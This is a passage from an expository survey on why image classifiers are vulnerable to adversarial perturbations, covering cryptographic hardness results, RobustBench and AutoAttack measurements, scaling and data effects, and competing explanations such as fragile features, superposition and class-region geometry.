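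Ignoring constants, about 69,000 examples contain enough information to pick a classifier with 1% robust error from 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates, provided that one of them is perfect. But checking the candidates one by one would take about 10³⁰¹ tests.

In the task described so far, even ordinary accuracy is unattainable. Bubeck and colleagues make it easy to achieve by adding one coordinate that is 0 for one class and a small number ρ for the other. A linear classifier can read the label from this coordinate, but an attacker who can change inputs by more than ρ can erase that information. Stable learning is hard in the new task because the original task was already hard to learn.

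The classes are also fairly close together relative to the size of the inputs. The stable classifier withstands perturbations of length up to roughly √(log d), while a typical input has length √d. For 3,072 dimensions, ignoring constants, this limit is about 5% of the input's length.

The theorem does not cover algorithms that inspect individual examples, such as nearest-neighbour classification. Bubeck and colleagues believe that the task is hard for these algorithms too, but cannot prove it. They point out that the only known problems that are exponentially hard for statistical-query algorithms but can be solved quickly by other methods involve systems of linear equations over finite fields.

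### Stable classifiers behind a secret key

Cryptography provides evidence that computing a stable network is hard however the learner uses its data. In *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*, Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018) build a classification task from a function that stretches a short random string into a longer one. No fast algorithm can tell the function's outputs from truly random strings. One class consists of these outputs and the other of random strings.

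Suppose the function turns 500 bits into 1,000. It has at most 2⁵⁰⁰ outputs among 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible strings, so the probability that a random string is within 100 bit flips of any output is less than one in two billion. A classifier that checks whether an input is within 50 bit flips of some output therefore remains correct when an attacker flips up to 50 bits. This classifier is stable, but it has to search through 2⁵⁰⁰ outputs, and no fast classifier does better than guessing on this task.

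Bubeck, Lee and their co-authors then use a generator with a secret key, which here is the two prime factors of a large number. Anyone with the key can quickly recognise the generator's outputs. Recognising them quickly without the key would contradict a standard assumption about the difficulty of a problem in number theory. A number of examples proportional to the key's length is enough to determine the key, but no fast learning algorithm can find it. An extra coordinate containing the label again makes the task easy when there is no attacker.

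*Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan, 2019) identifies a weakness in this construction. The key can be used to recognise intact outputs, but nobody knows a fast way to use it on damaged ones, so the classifier has to try every possible set of flipped bits. A 1,000-bit string has about 166 million possible sets of three flipped bits and about 10⁸⁵ possible sets of 50.

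An error-correcting code solves the problem by adding redundant bits, so that a decoder can restore a damaged message. A secret key selects a function F that assigns 0 or 1 to every string x. Without the key, no fast algorithm can predict F(x) for a new x better than by guessing. An input of class 0 encodes the pair (x, F(x)), and an input of class 1 encodes (x, 1 − F(x)). Each input also begins with an unencoded bit that gives its class.

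An ordinary learner reads the first bit. If an attacker erases that bit, the learner has to predict F(x), which it cannot do. Someone with the key decodes the rest, computes F(x) and compares the two. This works even if the attacker flips an eighth of the bits, such as 100 in a string of 800. The proof assumes only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. Replacing F with a function that no fast algorithm can compute gives a task where stable classifiers exist but all are slow.

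These tasks all attach the label to the input in a single fragile coordinate, which seems artificial. Degwekar and colleagues also construct a task without such a coordinate. One class consists of strings that satisfy a hidden system of linear equations, and the other consists of the same strings with every bit reversed. A learner can find the equations from examples and even generate new inputs of each class. But if the attacker flips a few bits at random, about 10 in a string of 10,000, the equations no longer hold exactly. Telling the classes apart then means solving learning parity with noise, a problem cryptographers believe is hard. A secret key again makes a fast and stable classifier possible.

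### Attackers with limited computing power

Computational limits can also protect a classifier. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) constructs problems where small adversarial perturbations exist, but an attacker with limited computing power rarely finds them. Such a classifier is still unstable, since the perturbations exist. The paper also proves that this kind of protection is possible only if some problems in NP are hard.

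More recent work considers defenders that can compute after the attack. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (2025) uses cryptography to construct tasks on which an attacker can defeat every model that is fixed in advance within a given training budget. A defender that takes more time on each input can still answer correctly by continuing a long calculation from the point the attacker's input has reached. A longer procedure can therefore be stable on these tasks even when no fixed network within the budget is. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025) measured attacks on a range of tasks with unambiguous rules and found that they succeeded less often when the model used more computation to answer.

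### Whether image classification resembles these problems

Bubeck and colleagues argue that adversarial perturbations may be an unavoidable result of limited computing power. They take human vision as evidence that stable image classifiers exist, and their theorem on sample sizes suggests that lack of data is not the main obstacle. But they say the most important open question for their thesis is whether a computational limit can be proved for natural data. Such a proof would first need a mathematical definition of natural images, and researchers have not agreed on one.

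Degwekar and colleagues are more sceptical. They prove that if a task has a fast, stable classifier that no fast learner can find, then one-way functions exist. After an attacker perturbs the inputs, a stable classifier can still tell the two classes apart, so their distributions differ, but they look the same to every efficient algorithm because no fast learner can tell them apart. By a known theorem, any such pair of distributions yields a one-way function. Under some further conditions, the task also yields a weak form of public-key encryption, which lets strangers exchange secret messages.

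They would find it very surprising if classifying photographs produced cryptography. On their optimistic reading, natural tasks with a stable classifier also have a fast training method that nobody has discovered yet. They call the result "win-win" because cryptographers gain a new tool if that reading is wrong.

This argument is weaker than it first seems. Degwekar and colleagues warn that they use a demanding definition of hardness, under which a task is hard only if one efficient attacker can reduce every fast learner to guessing. Adversarial training already does much better than guessing on CIFAR-10, so image classification as a whole does not meet the definition, though getting from moderate to nearly perfect stability could still be hard. The definition also counts a learner as fast if its running time grows like any power of the input size d, even though a method that takes d¹⁰ steps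 would be useless for photographs.

The argument also allows any number of examples up to a power of the input size, whereas real image collections are limited. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025) proves, assuming only that NP-hard problems have no fast solutions, that some learning problems are hard for algorithms that must be fast and use few examples. The paper concerns ordinary learning, but if stable image classification were hard in the same way, that hardness would not necessarily provide a way to build cryptography.

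## How the theory compares with measurements on trained networks

The most stable CIFAR-10 network on public record gets about a quarter of the test images wrong when an attacker can change every pixel value by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps. On ImageNet, where the allowed change is half as large, the best network gets about 40% wrong. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues) ranks such networks under a standard set of attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) noted in July that the newest network in the ranking dates from 2024.

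| Images and budget | Most stable network, clean | Most stable network, attacked | Ordinary network, clean | Ordinary network, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 95.54% | 84.97% | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 78.62% | 59.68% | 76.52% | 0.00% |

The ordinary networks are smaller than the stable ones, so stability reduces clean accuracy by more than the table shows. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues reached 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a weaker attack with the first perturbation budget.

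### How AutoAttack estimates robust accuracy

The standard test, AutoAttack, runs four attacks and counts an image as safe only if all of them fail. Two follow the gradient of a loss, as adversarial training does, but they adjust the step size as they run and use different losses. The third searches for the nearest point where the network's answer changes. The fourth uses no gradients and tries random changes to square patches of the image.

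Weaker attacks overstate a network's robustness. One small network in *Robust Alignment* (2026) is 53.20% accurate on CIFAR-10 under a common ten-step gradient attack, 51.68% under a hundred-step version and 47.72% under AutoAttack. A weak attack can also reverse the ranking of two networks. Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal (2022), in *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*, trained networks of several sizes on ImageNet against a one-step attack. The largest was more accurate than the middle one under the ten-step attack (52.22% versus 51.50%) but less accurate under AutoAttack (43.78% versus 45.24%). Training the largest network against a two-step attack raised its accuracy under AutoAttack to 47.60%.

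AutoAttack gives only an upper limit on robust accuracy, because a better attack may exist. Croce and colleagues therefore accept results from attacks designed for a particular network. They also exclude networks that answer partly at random, since this randomness often obstructs the attack without removing the perturbations. Bunzel reports 75.28% for one CIFAR-10 network that uses a method called MeanSparse, which would put it first, but the ranking lists it at 73.10%. The other MeanSparse networks that Bunzel singles out show similar differences of two to three points. Stronger attacks on MeanSparse would explain the differences, though neither source gives the reason.

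Making networks more stable also lowers their accuracy on clean images. Bunzel compared 184 adversarially trained networks with ordinary networks of the same or a closely related architecture. The average drop in accuracy was 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 with the ℓ∞ budget, 3.5 with the ℓ2 budget, 8.5 on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs. About half of the comparisons use a related architecture because nobody had published a figure for the exact one. With exact matches only, the CIFAR-100 drop is 14.0 points and the others barely change.

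### What more data and larger networks add

Extra training images have produced some of the largest gains in stability. In 2020, Gowal, Qin and colleagues adversarially trained a WideResNet-70-16, an image classifier with 70 layers and about 267 million parameters. Its accuracy under attack was 57.14% when it was trained on only the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, and 65.87% when additional photographs were included. Accuracy on unaltered images also rose, from 85.29% to 91.10%. These results agree with the prediction of Schmidt and colleagues that stability can require many more examples than accuracy. They also show that the network trained on fewer images had not reached an unavoidable trade-off like the one in the model of Tsipras and colleagues, where any gain in stability reduces accuracy.

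A later experiment complicates the first conclusion. In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) trained an image generator on only the original 50,000 images and used it to make 100 million new ones. With these, the same architecture reached 66.10%, about the same as with the additional photographs. The generated images contain no information about the world beyond what is in the originals and the assumptions built into the generator. Most of the earlier shortfall therefore came from how adversarial training used its examples, not from missing information in them. The lower bound of Schmidt and colleagues doesn't rule this out, because it assumes a learner with no prior knowledge, and a generator's design supplies some.

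Training for longer on the same images can make a network less robust to attacks on new ones. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues and tracked the error under attack throughout training. The error on test images fell to 43.2% shortly after they first reduced the learning rate, then rose to 51.4% by the end, while the error on training images kept falling. This pattern is called robust overfitting. Stopping at the best point in training gave nearly all the improvement that newer training methods had claimed up to then. The effect is still common enough that *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) reports results from the best and final stages of training separately.

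Robust overfitting is compatible with Hanneke and Shaeiri's theorem but is weak evidence for it, because their learner takes a vote among many robust minimisers, while these experiments follow one network at a time.

Larger networks also help if they are trained adversarially. With the 100 million generated images, networks of about 11, 37 and 267 million parameters reached 58.50%, 63.38% and 66.10%. Increasing width alone helps less. In three pairs of 34-layer networks in *RobustBench*, each pair from a single paper, doubling the width roughly quadruples the number of parameters and adds 0.7 to 0.8 points.

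Vardi and colleagues predict that extra width won't make a network stable under ordinary training, and they found this in experiments with up to 8,000 units. The zeros in the table are consistent with that prediction but don't test it, because they come from only one size of network per dataset. The gains from size under adversarial training don't contradict the theorem, which covers only the ordinary loss. They fit better with the results on size, because a larger architecture can represent a stable network and adversarial training pushes the optimiser towards one.

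The law of robustness is harder to match with these results. Under the law, a smooth fit to n noisy examples in d dimensions requires about nd parameters. For 100 million generated images, that is about 307 billion parameters, more than a thousand times as many as in the network that became more stable by training on them. The results don't contradict the law, because it applies only to networks that fit their labels more closely than the noise allows, and adversarial training on so many images doesn't fit the labels that closely. Still, anyone who used nd to choose the size of a stable network would have wrongly concluded that the extra images were a mistake.

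In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) fitted curves relating robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 to network size, the amount of data and the quality of generated images. They used the curves to train the network that now leads the ranking. The curves level off near 90%, and getting close to that would take an impractical amount of computing. In a small test, people also scored only about 90% on attacked images, because some of the perturbations had changed what the picture showed. Human vision is therefore good evidence that a classifier stable to perturbations of 8 brightness steps exists for most CIFAR-10 images, but not for all of them.

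A broader comparison found less benefit from data. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. Ten times as much data lowered the success rate of attacks by 3.2% on average, and a model ten times as large lowered it by 13.4%. Their tests include general image corruptions, so these figures can't be converted into robust accuracy against worst-case perturbations. Carmon and colleagues' result is more relevant to those perturbations. An ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network had 0% robust accuracy even with ten times as many extra images as labelled ones.

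### Learning from apparently wrong labels

The best-known experiment on why ordinary training tends to produce unstable solutions on real photographs is in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* by Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019). They define a feature as any function f of the image, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With labels y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive when an attacker picks the worst allowed perturbation for every image. The weak coordinates in the model of Tsipras and colleagues are useful but not robustly useful. Ilyas and colleagues claim that photographs contain many such features and that networks use them.

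To test it, Ilyas and colleagues trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10. For each training image, they chose a target class and computed a perturbation that made the network choose that class. The perturbation's ℓ2 length was at most 0.5, which is under 2% of the length of a typical image. They then labelled the perturbed image with the target class. To a person, the resulting training set looks mislabelled, with a dog labelled "cat" or a ship labelled "truck". They trained a new network from scratch on this set and tested it on normal images with their correct labels.

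| How they chose the target class | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Restricted ImageNet test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No perturbation, true labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| At random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Always the next class in the list | 43.7% | 64.4% |

In the last row's training set, for example, every dog has the same wrong label, so a network that learned what dogs look like would mislabel every dog in the test set. The trained network's accuracy was 43.7%, against 10% for guessing, and this has to come from the perturbations. A second network could therefore learn whatever fooled the first and use it to classify unmodified photographs.

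A companion experiment used an adversarially trained network to build images that kept only the features that network relied on. Ordinary training on these images produced a network that was fairly accurate and appeared to have gained some stability.

The perturbation in the theorem of Vardi and colleagues has just the property this experiment needs. Take m perpendicular training points of length √d with labels yᵢ, and let s be their label-weighted sum. The simple classifier sign(s·x) gets every point right. Subtracting yᵢηs from each xᵢ flips all its answers once η exceeds 1/m. Now reverse every label to match the flipped answers, and train a new classifier the same way, by adding up label times input:

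−y₁(x₁ − y₁ηs) − … − yₘ(xₘ − yₘηs) = (mη − 1)s.

Since η exceeds 1/m, this is a positive multiple of s, so the new classifier gives every point the same label as the old one, although all its training labels were wrong. For 2,500 points of length 100 in 10,000 dimensions, the perturbation has to be only slightly longer than 2. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024) prove results of this kind for two-layer networks trained on perpendicular data in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*.

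### Objections to the feature account

Several researchers accept the measurements but dispute what Ilyas and colleagues concluded from them. Wallace (2019) obtained a similar effect without perturbing any images. He trained a second network only on images that a first network had misclassified, labelled with its wrong answers, and the second network still did well on correctly labelled test images. In both experiments the labels come from a trained network, so they may pass on what that network has learned about the classes, much as a small network can learn by imitating a large one. This makes it harder to conclude that the perturbations are features of the data rather than a record of how the first network represents it.

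Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built perturbations that fool one network but not others. A new network trained on images with these perturbations learned almost nothing useful for normal images. So some adversarial perturbations contain no general feature, and the experiment of Ilyas and colleagues shows only that a standard attack tends to find perturbations that do.

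*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Ang Li, Yifei Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports that the fragile features are of little use to networks that learn by other methods, such as filling in missing parts of an image. It also reports that networks trained on the supposedly robust images from the companion experiment were largely unstable when tested with AutoAttack. I think the second result is more damaging to the original account, because it removes the evidence that cleaning the data is enough to make a network stable.

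In 2025, researchers looked for the cause inside the network instead. A layer often represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features' directions have to overlap, an arrangement called superposition. Suppose the direction for "cat" overlaps by 0.1 with the directions of 100 unrelated features. Raising each of those features' activations by 0.1 adds 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 to the network's value for "cat", even though the image is no more catlike.

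In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) changed how much feature directions overlapped in small artificial networks and found that stability changed too. Adversarial training also reduced the overlap. In a ResNet-18, they tested only the effect of adversarial training on overlap, so it remains open whether reducing overlap would make a real image classifier stable. In *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) predicted the form of an attack from how the feature directions were arranged.

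The averaged network of Li, Pan, Lyu and Li also merges many features into one number, which an attacker can shift by nudging all of them. But the two accounts differ on width. If features overlap because the layer has too few dimensions, a wider layer should help. In the averaging theorem, training merges the features even though the network has plenty of units, so a wider layer need not help. The width experiments of Vardi and colleagues support the averaging account, but only for random points, which share no features.

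### Perturbations that work on other networks and other images

Testing whether perturbations transfer, meaning that those made for one network also work on another, distinguishes the theories better than testing whether perturbations exist. In a network with random weights, the harmful direction depends on those weights. For two independent networks with 3,072 inputs, the directions are nearly perpendicular, so a step that changes the first network's score by 1.4 typically changes the second's by about 0.03. The perturbations that Melamed and colleagues describe lie outside the subspace of the data and likewise depend on the starting weights. Neither theory predicts the transfer that Szegedy and colleagues saw in 2013.

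The single-vector attack of Vardi and colleagues transfers between networks trained on the same data because it depends only on the training set. But Szegedy and colleagues trained their two networks on separate halves of the digit images. If all the images were perpendicular, the label-weighted sums of the two halves would also be perpendicular, and the attack would not transfer. Frei and colleagues' clustered version of the theorem fits better because both halves contain the same ten digits, so they give nearly the same cluster centres and attack.

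Ilyas and colleagues trained several architectures on relabelled images made with one ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from these images also tended to be the most easily fooled by the ResNet-50's perturbations. We would expect this if perturbations transfer because networks learn the same fragile features.

One perturbation can also work on many images. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (*Universal adversarial perturbations*, 2017) looked for a single pattern that would change a network's answer on as many ImageNet photographs as possible while changing each pixel value by at most 10 brightness steps. The pattern they found for each of six networks changed 78% to 94% of that network's answers on new photographs. The pattern made for VGG-19 also changed more than half of each other network's answers.

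Several theorems predict that a single perturbation can fool a network on many inputs, so finding one in trained networks doesn't tell us which theorem is right. Bastounis and colleagues construct such a perturbation, and even random ReLU networks have one direction that works for almost every input. The size of the perturbation is more informative. In the two-unit network for clustered data, the shared direction is also the shortest attack on a typical input, but real networks have shorter attacks. Their shared perturbation is 10 brightness steps, or 0.039 on a scale of 0 to 1, which is six times the average distortion that Szegedy and colleagues needed when they designed a separate perturbation for each photograph. A shared direction can therefore account for only part of the fragility.

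### What training does with a planted shortcut

The fixed-architecture theorem proves that an accurate but fragile network exists, but not that training would find it. To test this, Thesing, Antun and Hansen (2019) trained networks on similar data in *What do AI algorithms actually learn?*. The labels alternate over seven intervals of the first coordinate, between 0.74 and 1, and every training point lies at least 0.01 from the nearest change of label. In some training sets, the second coordinate also determines the label, because it is 0.0001 for label 1 and 0 for label 0. In the others, the second coordinate is always 0.

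| Training points | Second coordinate | What the network learned |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Gives the label away | To read the second coordinate |
| 5,000 | Gives the label away | To read the second coordinate |
| 5,000 | Always 0 | Neither rule |
| 10,000 | Always 0 | The true rule |

Thesing and colleagues call the rule based on the second coordinate a false structure because it matches the true labels on the training data but not elsewhere. When they set the second coordinate to 0, the networks that had learned this rule output 0 for every input. A change of 0.0001, one hundredth of what the true labels can withstand, was enough to cause this.

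This result goes further than the theorem in one respect. The network had 104 hidden units, and the paper proves that this architecture contains a stable network that uses only the first coordinate. The optimiser, Adam, did not find it, so the failure came from training rather than the size of the network. Thesing and colleagues conclude that no amount of data containing the shortcut would lead to the true rule, but the evidence is thin, since they report only one run with 7 such points and one with 5,000.

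The second experiment uses images of 32 × 32 pixels with a light stripe, three pixels wide, on a dark background. The task is to tell vertical stripes from horizontal ones. In the 60 training images, every pixel is 0.01 brighter than normal if the stripe is vertical and 0.01 darker if it is horizontal. No person would notice this, but the differences add up over 1,024 pixels, so the pixel values sum to 106.24 for a vertical stripe and 85.76 for a horizontal one.

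A small convolutional network trained on these images was 100% accurate on 1,000 new ones whose brightness differences were nearly the same as in training. When Thesing and colleagues swapped the differences, making vertical-stripe images darker and horizontal-stripe images brighter, its accuracy was 0%. The swap changes each pixel's value by about 0.02 and the whole image by about 0.64 in the ℓ2 norm, whereas an image of a vertical stripe and one of a horizontal stripe are about 13 apart in the same norm.

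Even here, the network's rule is hard to identify exactly. If it had simply compared the sum with 96, its scores would have stayed at 100% and 0% for any brightness difference. With differences between 0.006 and 0.007, they were 98.5% and 0.6%. The researchers also reran the code a few times to get a network with exactly 0%, since training sometimes led to a slightly different rule. These experiments support the idea that training produces networks that rely on a simple, fragile shortcut when one is available. They can't show how much of the instability on photographs has this cause, because nobody planted the shortcut there or has fully described it.

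### How much of image space a class fills

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) propose a geometric cause in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. They consider all the inputs that a network assigns to a class with probability above 0.9, whether or not those inputs resemble photographs. They argue that if the region for "cat" fills nearly all of image space, every picture of a dog must lie close to it.

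To sample a region, they start from an image of uniformly random pixel values. They repeatedly move it in the direction that raises the probability of the class, return any pixel that leaves the range from 0 to 1, and stop once the probability passes 0.9. They then measure how many dimensions the samples span. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances of the samples along their principal directions, the participation ratio is

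(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

The first measure equals 10 if the samples vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the rest. The second compares the distances from each sample to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. These distances become almost equal in high dimensions.

For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the participation ratio is about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. For the real photographs of a class, it is about 10, or about 20 by the neighbour method. For an ordinary ImageNet network, it is more than 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for photographs. The figures are similarly high for CLIP, which matches images to captions, and are as high for a caption of random letters as for "a photo of a bedroom".

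Salvatore and colleagues then compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks from the public ranking. More stable networks had lower participation ratios, down to about 250 for the most stable. Samples from most regions look like static. But in a network with 71.07% robust accuracy, the samples for deer, dog and horse, with ratios between 80 and 140, are recognisable as those animals.

They explain the connection with a toy model in which a class fills a randomly placed ellipsoid of d dimensions inside a space of D dimensions. If R is the root-mean-square radius of the ellipsoid, the average squared distance from a random image to it is about

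(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)².

Each dimension the ellipsoid lacks adds 1/6 to the squared distance. In a simulation with D = 3,072, the squared distance falls from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for a full-dimensional one.

The squared distance falls a lot, but even for a class of full dimension it is still 50 in the toy model, which is a distance of 7.1. The usual attacker can change each pixel value by up to 8 brightness steps, which gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of at most 1.74. The class is therefore about four times as far away as this attacker can reach, so something else must bring the class regions of real networks so close to the photographs.

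The measured correlation is also partly built into the method. A million unaltered noise images would give a participation ratio of about 3,063, because random noise varies equally in all directions. The ordinary network's figure of 3,060 is almost the same, which suggests that the sampler hardly had to change the noise before the network classified it as a cat. That is itself a form of instability, so the comparison of 18 networks partly correlates one measure of instability with another. Salvatore and colleagues did check the distances from photographs for one class, trucks, and found that they are positively correlated with the distances from noise.

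The 0.9 threshold also matters. Ordinary networks are often more than 95% confident on real photographs, but the stable ones are typically only 60% to 70% confident on the ones they classify correctly. The sampler therefore has to make a stable network far more confident than it is on most real images, so the sampler moves further from its starting point. Dividing all of a network's scores by the same number greater than 1 would shrink its high-confidence regions without changing any of its answers or robust radii.

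Stability also doesn't strictly require small regions. One could alter a stable network so that it confidently answers "cat" on every input at a distance of more than 5 from all photographs. Its robust accuracy would stay the same, because no permitted perturbation reaches that far, but the region for "cat" would now include nearly all of image space. The theorem of Pal and colleagues implies that the photographs of some class occupy a tiny volume if a stable classifier exists, but it doesn't restrict how the classifier labels static.

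Adversarial training could therefore produce both the stability and the smaller regions, without either causing the other. To test whether smaller regions cause stability, researchers would have to shrink the regions another way, such as by training a network to make low-confidence predictions on noise, and then measure its robust accuracy on photographs.
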